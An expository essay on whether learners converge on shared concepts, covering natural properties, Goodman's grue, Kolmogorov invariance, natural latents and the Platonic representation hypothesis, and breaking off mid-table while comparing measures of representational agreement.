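Ten objects, some of them swans and one a teapot, can form 1,024 different classes, counting the empty class and the class of all ten. Any two of the objects are both in 256 of these classes, both outside another 256, and separated by the remaining 512. These numbers are the same for two swans as for a swan and the teapot. So if every class counts equally as a property, no two things are more alike than any other two.

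The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, responded to this kind of problem by singling out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that give things their causal powers. Having an electric charge is more natural than being charged and not part of a fish, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*. Theodore Sider, in *Lewis on Naturalness*, contrasts being a deer with being either a deer, a chair or a coin in his pocket. People who believe in natural properties hold that these differences in naturalness would exist even if no intelligent life had ever evolved. Their opponents think we project our own interests onto the world.

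Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis suggested that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to discover. Sider objected that everyday properties such as being green may have only infinitely long definitions in those terms, which would make them all equally natural. Many philosophers still treat the length of a property's definition as a rough guide to its naturalness.

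Lewis's best argument for natural properties comes from his account of laws. He takes the laws of nature to be the regularities in the best summary of everything that happens, meaning the true summary that best balances simplicity and informativeness. But simplicity depends on vocabulary. However complicated a theory is, we could coin a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the theory is true, and then state the whole theory as "Everything is F". The best summary could then include every truth and still be simple, so every accidental regularity would count as a law. Lewis prevents this by requiring the basic vocabulary to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

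This shows that a measure of simplicity needs some restriction on vocabulary, but the restriction might not come from nature. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild Lewis's accounts of laws, counterfactuals and reference without perfectly natural properties.

Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) extended Lewis's idea from properties to the whole of language, including logical words such as "and" and "there is". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that it is better in itself to think in terms that match the world's structure, so someone with badly chosen concepts is doing worse than someone with good ones even if both believe the same facts. Shamik Dasgupta doubts this. For any feature that is supposed to make natural properties matter, such as making things similar, he describes a gerrymandered counterpart and asks why the original should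 matter more. Whichever of them is right, log loss does not reward what Sider values, because it depends only on the probabilities that a model assigns.

### Grue

The most famous gerrymandered property is "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in his 1954 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) uses a version in which a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before 2050. A thing does not have to change colour to be grue.

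Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Everybody expects green, and Goodman's puzzle is to explain what justifies that expectation.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it artificial. He defined "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and observed before 2050, or green and not observed before then. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before 2050". Goodman concluded that "green" is the better word for predictions because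 people have a long record of using it in successful ones. For Lewis, the difference is that being green is the more natural property.

The miner's emerald will eventually show which hypothesis is right, but either vocabulary can express that hypothesis. If the emerald is green, someone who uses "grue" and "bleen" can say that emeralds observed before 2050 are grue and all others are bleen, and will make the same predictions as someone who says all emeralds are green. Predictive pressure therefore selects between hypotheses, but can't select between vocabularies that express them equally well.

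But a realist can point to a physical difference between green and grue. A green detector needs only a light sensor and a filter, while a grue detector also needs information about when people first saw the object. An image classifier that receives only pixels couldn't learn to recognise grue, because it must give identical images the same answer whatever the objects' history. A language model that reads dated reports could learn it. Someone who wants to treat grue as basic could try to redescribe the sensor and the light in similar terms, but they would have to redescribe the rest of physics too.

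### How much can the choice of language matter?

A theorem about computer programs puts a limit on how far two vocabularies can disagree about simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x in a programming language U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program in U that prints x and stops. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, applies to any two general-purpose languages U and V:

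K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that can run programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program that prints x, so c need be no more than the length of the interpreter. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x. The same argument with the languages swapped gives a limit in the other direction.

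Lewis's trick of stating a whole theory as "Everything is F" is like inventing a language with a single command that prints an entire encyclopedia. The encyclopedia would be extremely simple in that language, but a translator into an ordinary language would have to contain the whole encyclopedia, so c would be enormous.

Goodman's emeralds show how much the constant can matter. Suppose that in a language with basic words for green and blue, "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 60. In a language with basic words for grue and bleen, the lengths are swapped. A standard rule gives a hypothesis of length L a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. A learner with our vocabulary then starts with odds of 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) to one in favour of green, while a learner with the other vocabulary starts with the same odds in favour of grue. Observing a million green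 emeralds before 2050 changes neither learner's odds, because both hypotheses predicted them all.

The evidence starts to change the odds after 2050. If observers misreport the colour one time in a thousand, each new report of a green emerald multiplies the odds for green by 999. Four reports bring the second learner almost to even odds, and a fifth makes it nearly certain that emeralds are green.

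The starting language can determine which concept looks simpler until the data separates the hypotheses, and then its effect fades. Large regularities depend less on the choice of language than small ones do. If a description saves a million bits in one language, it saves nearly as much in any other language whose translator takes ten thousand bits. But switching between those languages may well reverse the ranking of two descriptions that differ by only a hundred bits. Neural networks don't choose among written programs, but their bias towards simple forms may similarly differ between designs.

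### Could the world have its own description?

Hilary Putnam argued that no description of the world is uniquely correct. In his example from the 1980s, a world contains three individuals. Someone who counts in the ordinary way finds three objects. Some logicians also count every combination of individuals as an object, so they find seven: three single individuals, three pairs and one trio. Each side can translate whatever the other says, and Putnam thought there was no further fact about how many objects there really are. Sider disagrees because he thinks one meaning of "there is" fits the world's structure better than the others.

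Putnam also had a more technical argument, which Lewis restates. Suppose the only constraint on what our words refer to is that our theory must come out true. Then the words could refer to almost anything. If "Alice" refers to Alice and "tall" applies to Alice alone, "Alice is tall" is true. It is still true if "Alice" refers to Bob and "tall" applies to Bob alone. In general, if we shuffle the things in a world in any way and change what every word refers to in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

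Lewis accepts that the words would then have no definite meaning, but thinks our words obviously do have fairly definite meanings. He concludes that something besides our theory must help to fix those meanings, and proposes that natural properties are easier to refer to than unnatural ones. He applies the same idea to objects. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at the edge of a cat called Bruce, but not at the edge of the cat-shaped chunk of air, carpet and dust that is always a few steps behind him.

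The example of Bruce the cat supports Lewis's view better than the argument about words does. People might fix what their words mean through causal contact or shared practice, although Lewis thinks a causal account would itself need natural properties. But the physical boundary around Bruce exists whether or not anyone has a word for cats. A predictor also has reason to track that boundary, because Bruce's position helps predict many things that the position of the chunk behind him doesn't. This shows that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others, but not that one way is best.

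### Patterns and structure

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" defends a position between Lewis's and Putnam's. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than listing it piece by piece, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, listing a grid of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes, except for a random 1% that are the wrong colour, an efficient description needs only a short rule for the stripes and about 73 bits for the exceptions. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so there is still a pattern. If half are wrong, the exceptions take about 900 bits, as many as the full list, so there is no pattern.

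Dennett accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same data. One might use a very simple pattern and tolerate many exceptions, while the other uses a more complicated pattern with fewer. Both patterns are real, and which is better depends on how much mistakes and effort matter to the person using it. Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs, which he thought were real because they let us predict people with so little effort. In the example of the woman looking for her keys, her belief about the drawer would be real on this view even if a model that computed with quantum fields never used it.

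In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross extended Dennett's idea. They argue that what exists depends on the scale at which we describe the world, so that apples are real patterns at our scale even though nothing in the physics of single atoms corresponds to them. They also defend a form of structural realism, the view that we learn more from science about the relations between things than about the things themselves. The standard example is Augustin-Jean Fresnel's work on light in the 1820s. He assumed that light was a vibration in an invisible medium and worked out equations for how much of it a surface reflects. Physicists later abandoned the medium but kept the equations.

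The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for structural realism in 1928. If we say only that some relations with a certain structure exist among things, we have said almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things has such relations. Putnam used the same freedom when he reassigned what words refer to. A structural realist has to say which relations count, and that requires something like Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural properties, or Dennett's requirement that a pattern be useful for prediction.

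Physics offers examples of descriptions that share all their predictions but disagree about what the world contains. Physicists call such a relationship a duality. In string theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings. If one direction of space curls round into a circle of radius R, a closed string can travel around the circle and can also wrap around it. With n units of momentum and w wrappings, these contribute

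(n/R)² + (wR)²

to the square of the string's mass, in suitable units. If R is 2, n is 3 and w is 1, the total is 2.25 + 4 = 6.25. Now let R be ½ and exchange the two whole numbers, so that n is 1 and w is 3. The total is 4 + 2.25, which is 6.25 again. The match holds for every string, and it extends to the theory's other predictions. One description has a circle four times as wide as the other, and no experiment could tell which is right.

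No experiment has confirmed string theory, so this is only an example of what a world could be like. A structural realist would say that only what the two descriptions share is real. Someone who believes in a privileged set of concepts could insist that the circle has one true size, but would have to accept that nobody could discover it. Both descriptions would give a model the same loss, but they might not take the same amount of computation, because some dualities turn a very hard calculation in one description into an easy one in the other. A learner with limited computing power would then have reason to use whichever description was easier for each problem, and might end up with both.

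### What "reality" means in the Platonic representation hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is the claim that networks trained on different data and tasks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and named it after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the world that casts them. Researchers can measure whether networks converge, and most philosophical critics accept that they do to some extent but object to the conclusion about reality.

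Ramidi and Scharp quote the formal version. Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown distribution. Each kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, is a one-to-one function of the events. Certain networks learn how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance, which the pointwise mutual information measures:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

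For instance, if a tenth of scenes contain a fork, a tenth contain a plate and a twentieth contain both, the pair occurs five times as often as it would by chance, and its PMI is 2.32 bits. Since every observation corresponds to exactly one event, pictures and sentences have the same PMI values. With unlimited data and capacity, the networks would learn the same arrangement of items, up to a rotation.

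In this model, "reality" is a probability distribution over a list of events that somebody has already chosen, so the model can't show that some concepts are privileged. Suppose a tenth of scenes also contain a spoon, that spoons occur with plates only as often as chance predicts, and that no scene contains both a spoon and a fork. Someone who lists "cutlery" instead of "fork" and "spoon" finds cutlery in 20% of scenes and cutlery with a plate in 6%, so the PMI is now 1.58 bits. Both lists describe the same scenes correctly, but they give a network different statistics to learn. The one-to-one assumption is also very strong, since it requires a photograph of a closed box to reveal what is inside.

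*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the mathematics compares only relations between items, so it does not require ideal objects behind them. It draws instead on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category, such as games, may share only overlapping resemblances. On this reading, pictures and language match because people use both in the same activities, under the same physical constraints. The shared arrangement would then reflect human practice at a particular time, and would change as practice changed.

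Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations share a structure and take no position on whether that structure is accurate, but they reject the claim that it captures fundamental reality. They point out that the words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese both lie close to the words for serpents and monsters, although there are no dragons. Shared stories are enough to explain this similarity. Huh and colleagues could reply that stories are also part of what happens in the world, but then agreement between networks is no guide to what is fundamental.

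Another of their examples works less well. They note that a 10°C day is twice as hot as a 5°C day in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50 and 41, so "twice as hot" doesn't describe anything objective. But physicists found a scale on which such ratios are meaningful. Measured from absolute zero, the warmer day is less than 2% hotter. Better physics replaced an arbitrary feature of human scales with something that depends much less on us.

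Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can be read more modestly, as saying that networks converge on a shared statistical model, which implies nothing about the underlying reality. They object to the stronger reading, which Huh and colleagues encourage by comparing their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth over time. Fodor's puzzle about the dog and the badly lit horse arises here too, because agreement about which items are similar doesn't settle what an internal state represents.

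Another objection is that networks recover only the statistics of the world at a human scale. People design cameras for light that humans can see, and they photograph and write about what interests them. Two networks may therefore agree about chairs because both learned from people who live among chairs. Satellite images and medical scans would widen the range, but people also chose those instruments and what to point them at. This objection is strong against the evidence from ordinary photographs and text, but weaker as a general claim, because people's choice of instrument doesn't determine what it will record. For example, in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an apparatus to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that was supposed to carry light, but detected none.

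*The Sun is Good* (2025), an essay from the Topos Institute, takes the most radical position and denies that there is any ground truth to compare models with. Following Arthur Schopenhauer, it argues that the world in itself isn't divided into objects, and that objects exist only in our models. The essay still allows that models can be wrong. For example, the belief that vaccines cause autism conflicts with observations and with other models that seem reasonable. Even if the essay is right about objects, AI models can still be trained, because training compares their predictions with observations, such as the next token in a text, and never with the world in itself.

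The strongest realist reply is that very different kinds of evidence sometimes lead to the same concept. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin collected more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The estimates drew on phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the jittering of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. Nearly all of them fell between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. If molecules were just a human way of organising experience, this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.

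Critics of realism answer that successful theories have often relied on things that don't exist, such as caloric. But caloric never had independent measurements that agreed on how much of it there was, as molecules did. Perrin's result is good evidence that "molecule" refers to something that doesn't depend on us. It doesn't show that only one set of concepts can describe molecules. Networks trained on photographs and captions from the same internet don't provide comparable evidence, because their sources are far less independent than Perrin's measurements.

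### Which ground truth does divergence need?

The divergence hypothesis requires a data distribution with regularities that human concepts miss, but it doesn't require nature to favour one set of concepts. If a model's instruments can distinguish a poisonous mushroom from a harmless one that looks identical to us, the model benefits from making that distinction whether Lewis or Goodman is right about colours.

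If nature has no privileged set of concepts, then ours can't be mistaken and better models can't get closer to the right ones, so that version of the hypothesis fails. A concept could be worse than another only for a particular purpose, because it predicts less or takes more effort to use. Capable models could still move away from human concepts, but models with different sensors and tasks might move in different directions.

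If there are no privileged concepts, defenders of the rival hypothesis would also lose their simplest explanation of why all good learners should agree, which is that they are all discovering them. They would have to show instead that the data itself favours the same variables for very different learners, which is the aim of the theory of natural latents.

Even if a privileged set of concepts exists, learning it might make models' concepts more like ours. Electric charge is a good candidate for a natural property, and physicists already have the concept, so a model that learned it would become more like a physicist. For everyday concepts, much depends on the training data, because human text contains human concepts whether or not they match natural properties.

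## When must two learners end up with the same concept?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines a claim about the world with a claim about learners. The claim about the world is that most things have a short summary containing everything about them that matters far away. "Far away" might mean a few centimetres for a fly and thousands of kilometres for the sun. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives the example of a car wheel. Its effect on the rest of the car depends on only a few properties, such as its shape and how it turns, and not on the details of its atoms.

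According to the hypothesis, very different learners adopt the same summaries because these are the most efficient way to keep track of information that reaches them from a distance. AISafety.info describes the hypothesis as also including the claim that everyday human concepts are roughly these summaries. If so, aliens and superintelligent machines would use roughly the same concepts as we do.

Either claim could be true without the other. A spider doesn't learn the concept of a wheel, however easy wheels are to summarise. People all over the world can pick out Orion because they see it from almost the same place, but its stars lie at very different distances from us, and an observer in another part of the galaxy wouldn't see the shape.

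### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one learner can be sure that another's concepts contain its own. Their learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but they explain the observations with different latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly.

A latent mediates between two parts of the data if the parts are independent once we know the latent's value. For example, the molecules in two distant regions of a sealed container of gas tend to be fast or slow together because the regions share a temperature. Once we know that temperature, knowing about the molecules in one region doesn't help us predict those in the other. A latent is redundant if each part of the data is enough to determine it, as any small patch of a photographed bicycle might be enough to determine the bicycle's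 colour. A latent that mediates and is redundant is called a natural latent. Temperature is very nearly a natural latent, since a thermometer would give the same reading in either region. An earlier introduction to the theory, also called *Natural Latents*, suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Bob's latent B mediates between two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent A is redundant. Alice can then compute A from either part:

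A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

When B is fixed, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, so if they could still vary, learning one would reveal the other, and they wouldn't be independent. So A has only one possible value for each value of B, and anyone who knows B can work out A.

Alice also needs redundancy if she wants this guarantee whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is fully known, nothing in it is left to vary with X₂. He could equally use X₂. Alice can be sure of computing A in both cases only if each part of the data determines A. This result assumes that A is already a mediator. Without that assumption, a constant would also qualify, because it can be computed from any latent.

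If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so Alice and Bob draw exactly the same distinctions. They may still encode those distinctions differently, like the network that represented a ball by momentum and energy instead of mass and speed.

### What a good predictor must retain

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

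H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about A that remains once we know B. The mediation error ε_med is I(X₁; X₂|B), the information the two parts still share once we know B. The redundancy error ε_red is the most uncertainty about A that can remain once we know just one part.

To apply this inequality to a trained model, suppose the model reads X₁, retains only M, and predicts X₂. By the formula for predictive pressure, discarding the rest of X₁ raises its loss by I(X₂; X₁|M), which is also the mediation error of M. The uncertainty about A given M is therefore at most this avoidable loss plus 2ε_red. A model that predicts nearly as well as possible must retain enough information to determine any variable that X₁ and X₂ each clearly reveal.

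This counts against the idea that better predictors will discard human concepts, at least where those concepts are redundant in this sense. It gives little assurance that they will keep rare or minor concepts, because a model whose loss is a hundredth of a bit above the minimum might not retain a variable that carries only a thousandth of a bit.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Alice sees the first 500 flips and Bob sees the rest. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the standard error of each person's estimate of p is

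√(p(1 − p)/500),

which is at most 0.022. Their estimates will usually be within a few hundredths of each other, so they can talk about the coin's bias and mean nearly the same thing by it. If there are only two flips and each of them sees one, a fair coin will show them opposite results half the time. Someone who began by treating all biases as equally likely would, after seeing heads, give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. After seeing tails, they would give it 1/3. One flip is too little to reveal the bias, so two learners who have seen so little need not arrive at the same concept.

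Wentworth and Lorell calculate a similar case in which Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She also begins by treating all biases as equally likely. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because the coin might be close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first result. If each batch has one flip instead of 1,000, the 0.058 bits rises to 0.92, out of a maximum of 1.

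Both conditions are hard to meet at once, even with many flips. Two batches of 500 flips share about 3.4 bits of information. Which side came up more often is nearly redundant, but it accounts for at most one of those bits, so it is a poor mediator. The exact bias is a perfect mediator, but no finite number of flips determines it. Sorting the estimated bias into ten equal bands is a compromise, with mediation and redundancy errors of roughly two-thirds of a bit each.

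A looser definition of a natural latent allows variables that the data don't fully determine. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent meets the looser definition approximately, some latent also meets the strict one. They later noted in the online version of *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the question is still open.

### When the guarantee fails

Alice and Bob have to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, because the proof requires f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) to be equal in both their models. In the comments on *Natural Latents*, one reader hoped that rough agreement would be enough. In that case, if a superintelligence were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, its concepts there would have to translate into ours. A co-author replied that the theorems don't always hold when predictions differ slightly, though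 a version based on the lengths of computer programs does. Nielsen and colleagues similarly showed that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations.

A model that predicts much better than people do may have found variables that are redundant in the data but that people treat as noise. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people could compute those variables from their existing concepts. But if every part of the data reveals a human concept, a good enough predictor has to retain the information. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect that capable models will keep our concepts than that we will share all of theirs.

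Alice and Bob also have to divide the data in the same way. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant if they divide the photograph into patches, but not if they divide it into red, green and blue channels, because no single channel determines the colour. With channels, the bicycle's outline is redundant instead, since it shows up in every channel.

Some data have no useful natural latent. A father's height helps to predict his son's, but no fact about the pair can be reliably inferred from each height on its own. Two learners could make identical forecasts while one explains the resemblance by genes and the other by diet, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee any translation between their explanations. Other concepts depend on information that the parts provide only in combination, such as whether two halves of a torn banknote match. A commenter on the earlier introduction, *Natural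 Latents*, asked how the theory could deal with such information.

### Many concepts at once

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this approach to whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of the relevant tags. The clerks want to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to put those in a separate notebook with both tags. Otherwise a clerk who needed both subjects would fetch the same material twice.

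The notebooks stand for latents and the questions for the variables they explain. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same material nearly as efficiently as possible for every set of questions, each person's system of latents can be approximately translated into the other's. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result, in which a single notebook holds everything the questions have in common.

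Demski points out that some data can't be organised this well, even approximately, and that condensation ignores how much computation is needed. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples and discusses one in which the concepts only partly correspond. A random walk moves up or down by one at each step. Alice summarises it by its position at certain times, and Bob by its position at other times. Both can explain the walk equally well, because its future depends only on where it is now. None of Alice's variables is the same as any of Bob's, but a few of his from nearby times give a good estimate of each of hers, so they can translate between their concepts fairly well.

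### Sensors and goals

Some critics think learners share concepts mainly because the learners are alike. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an online essay, imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first develops a concept of blue. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis could limit it to systems with similar sensors, but the essay argues that they would also have to require similar environments, pressures and goals, until the hypothesis covered only nearly identical systems.

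The cameras aren't a counterexample to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because the two systems receive different data. A sufficiently capable system could also overcome the limits of its camera. In 1861 James Clerk Maxwell presented a colour photograph made from three black-and-white ones, which Thomas Sutton had taken through red, green and blue filters. A defender of the hypothesis similarly argues in the comments on the essay that people can't see infrared or radio waves, but came to need concepts of them as their abilities grew. The more two learners' sensors differ, the more capable they may have to be before their concepts agree.

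The essay's example about goals is harder to answer. A program plays a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels, which starts in a random pattern. It can move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores points for making a white rim around a black central square. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre".

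Since the starting pattern is random, none of these concepts helps to predict one pixel from another. They come from the scoring rules, so the game shows that learners can have useful concepts that a theory about the structure of data doesn't cover, but it doesn't refute that theory. One commenter suggests putting both programs on the same board. Each would then have a reason to learn the other's concepts in order to predict its moves, much as a language model needs the concept of a weed to predict what gardeners write.

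The defender of the hypothesis further claims that even learners with different goals will share concepts if their goals require general-purpose abilities. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker learners use only some of them. A learner could do without these abstractions only if it had vastly more data or computing power, like the model that computed with quantum fields. This makes the hypothesis bolder than it appears in the essay, but also harder to test, because if two learners formed different concepts, a defender could always say that one wasn't capable enough.

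### From information to use

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about what a learner's information determines, which may include things the learner never uses. A network could therefore retain all the information in a natural latent without having it as a concept. For example, a record of 500 coin flips determines a good estimate of the coin's bias, but a network that stored the record might never compute that estimate.

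They do give two reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. First, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that can carry only limited information from its input to its predictions would benefit from representing it. For instance, the number of heads in 500 flips takes about 9 bits to store, while the full record takes 500 bits and is no more useful for predicting the next flip. Second, a natural latent is the largest variable that every part of the data determines, so it is useful to a system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs.

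Wentworth and Lorell present both reasons as unproven intuitions. In the comments on *Natural Latents*, one of them warned that people who try to apply the theory directly to large language models are probably deeply confused. The theory can suggest which concepts to look for in a network, but only experiments can show whether the network uses them.

### Natural or merely convergent?

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, predicts that learners will agree on concepts when they have similar data, tasks and pressures, and disagree when these differ. This explains agreement without assuming that the world favours particular concepts. The essay compares concepts to the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but look alike because both animals have to swim fast without wasting energy. That shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which have none,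 hunt in the same water but look very different.

Two learners should agree on more concepts when they have more in common. According to the essay, aliens subject to the same physics should discover arithmetic and approximate objects. If they were also about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they would probably have categories like liquids and containers. Only those who studied Earth would be likely to share our concepts of money, smiles and promises. One of the essay's examples of fragile agreement is an image classifier that recognises apples in ordinary photographs but can mistake an apple for a toaster after tiny changes to the image. Training on several resolutions reduces this weakness.

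Researchers have proposed several other pressures that could make networks agree, and *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists three: training favours simple representations, larger networks have more possible solutions in common, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The first two come from the networks and how people train them. Even the third depends on which tasks developers choose, so agreement could reflect those choices as much as the structure of the world.

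A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* replies that the pressures to predict well and to use resources efficiently are nearly universal. If those two pressures are enough to produce a concept, almost any capable learner will have it, so it hardly matters whether we call it natural or convergent. The difference matters for concepts that also require a particular kind of body, network or upbringing. The commenter guesses that the human concept of "good" isn't natural, although it might still be useful to a learner that has to predict people.

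Another commenter objects that natural concepts would need a natural way of measuring similarity. Colours that cluster tightly when we describe them by their amounts of red, green and blue may be spread out when we describe them by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender answers that the theory relies on information instead of distance. That is a good answer, because an invertible change of coordinates within each part of the data doesn't change the information the parts share. But it doesn't settle how to divide the data into parts, as the photograph of the bicycle showed.

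If two networks of similar design learn the same concepts from the same data, both hypotheses can explain it. A better test would keep the environment the same and change the learners. Researchers could build a simulated world and calculate its natural latents from its statistics before training anything. They could then train networks with different designs, sensors and goals, and check which variables each one uses. If all the capable networks used the variables calculated in advance, that would be strong evidence that the concepts are natural. If the networks' concepts shifted whenever the researchers changed a design or a goal, they would be merely convergent. The researchers would have to measure ability separately, for example by how close each network's loss comes to the minimum, so that defenders of natural concepts couldn't blame every disagreement on a lack of ability.

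Researchers could also test the defender's claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set by training a series of networks whose goals change gradually from one to the next. If the set is discrete, the networks' concepts should stay the same over a range of goals and then switch abruptly. If concepts instead depend on the mix of pressures, their boundaries could shift a little with every change.

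Outside simulated worlds, people have few kinds of mind to compare. According to AISafety.info, the evidence from humans, some animals and AI models is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis, but there is no data from generally superhuman systems.

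## Are neural networks converging on one representation?

Researchers can read every internal number of a neural network, so networks are much easier to compare than people or animals. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 image models that differed in design, training data and task. The models that did well on a broad set of visual tests represented photographs in similar ways, while weak models' representations varied more. Language models and image models also became more alike as they improved, even when one had learned only from text and the other only from pictures. These trends led Huh and colleagues to propose the Platonic representation hypothesis.

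### Why convergence might happen

The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. If a model only has to tell mushrooms from berries, it can rely on colour, shape or texture. If it also has to predict which ones are poisonous, where they grow and what they look like from above, most of those options are no longer good enough. Huh and colleagues argue that predicting text or filling in the hidden parts of images amounts to doing many tasks at once. The range of adequate representations should therefore narrow as models train on more data.

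Greater capacity might have a similar effect. Suppose one representation is best for a given training objective. Two small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations instead, while two large ones can both get close to it and therefore to each other. This assumes there is a single best representation, but different representations often have the same log loss, as the two encodings of the ball do.

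A bias towards simplicity could break such ties. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. But simplicity can also make networks agree on something inaccurate. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on noisy data all first learned a compact representation that lost information. If several networks share a simple representation, that may reflect what is easy for networks to learn as well as what the world is like.

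### From co-occurrence to similarity

Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for convergence applies to one family of networks, called contrastive learners. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell real pairs, which occurred close together in time, from random combinations. A pair (a, b) turns up with probability P(a, b) among the real pairs and P(a)P(b) among the random ones. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the odds that a and b really occurred together are therefore P(a, b) to P(a)P(b). For the fork and the plate, these odds are five to one. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the odds.

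Now suppose the network represents each observation by a list of numbers, f(a), and uses the dot product f(a)·f(b) to estimate the log odds. Its loss is lowest when the estimate is correct, so training pushes the dot product towards the PMI plus a constant. In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, a pair of pictures has the same PMI as the corresponding pair of sentences, so an image network and a text network would learn matching dot products.

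Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one, so Huh and colleagues checked the idea on colours. They arranged colours once by how often the colours occur near each other in small photographs, and once by how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched a standard map that places colours closer together the more alike they look to people.

### Two measures of agreement

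Most of the later dispute is about how to measure agreement. One measure, mutual nearest-neighbour agreement, starts from a single item, such as a photograph of a husky and its caption. Researchers find the k photographs that the image network represents as most similar to the husky photograph, and the k captions that the language model represents as most similar to the husky caption. The husky's score is the share of the k items that have their photograph in the first list and their caption in the second. If k is 3, and the closest photographs show a wolf, a fox and a sledge while the closest captions describe a wolf, a sledge and a poodle, the score is 2/3. Researchers then average the scores of all items.

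Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of items. In its common linear form, it subtracts the average representation from each item's representation and then takes the dot product of every pair. This gives a table of similarities K for one network and L for the other, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all the entries in the tables. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. If each network represents an item by just one number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' numbers.

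The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two networks represent six items like this:

| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| husky | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 1 | 3 |
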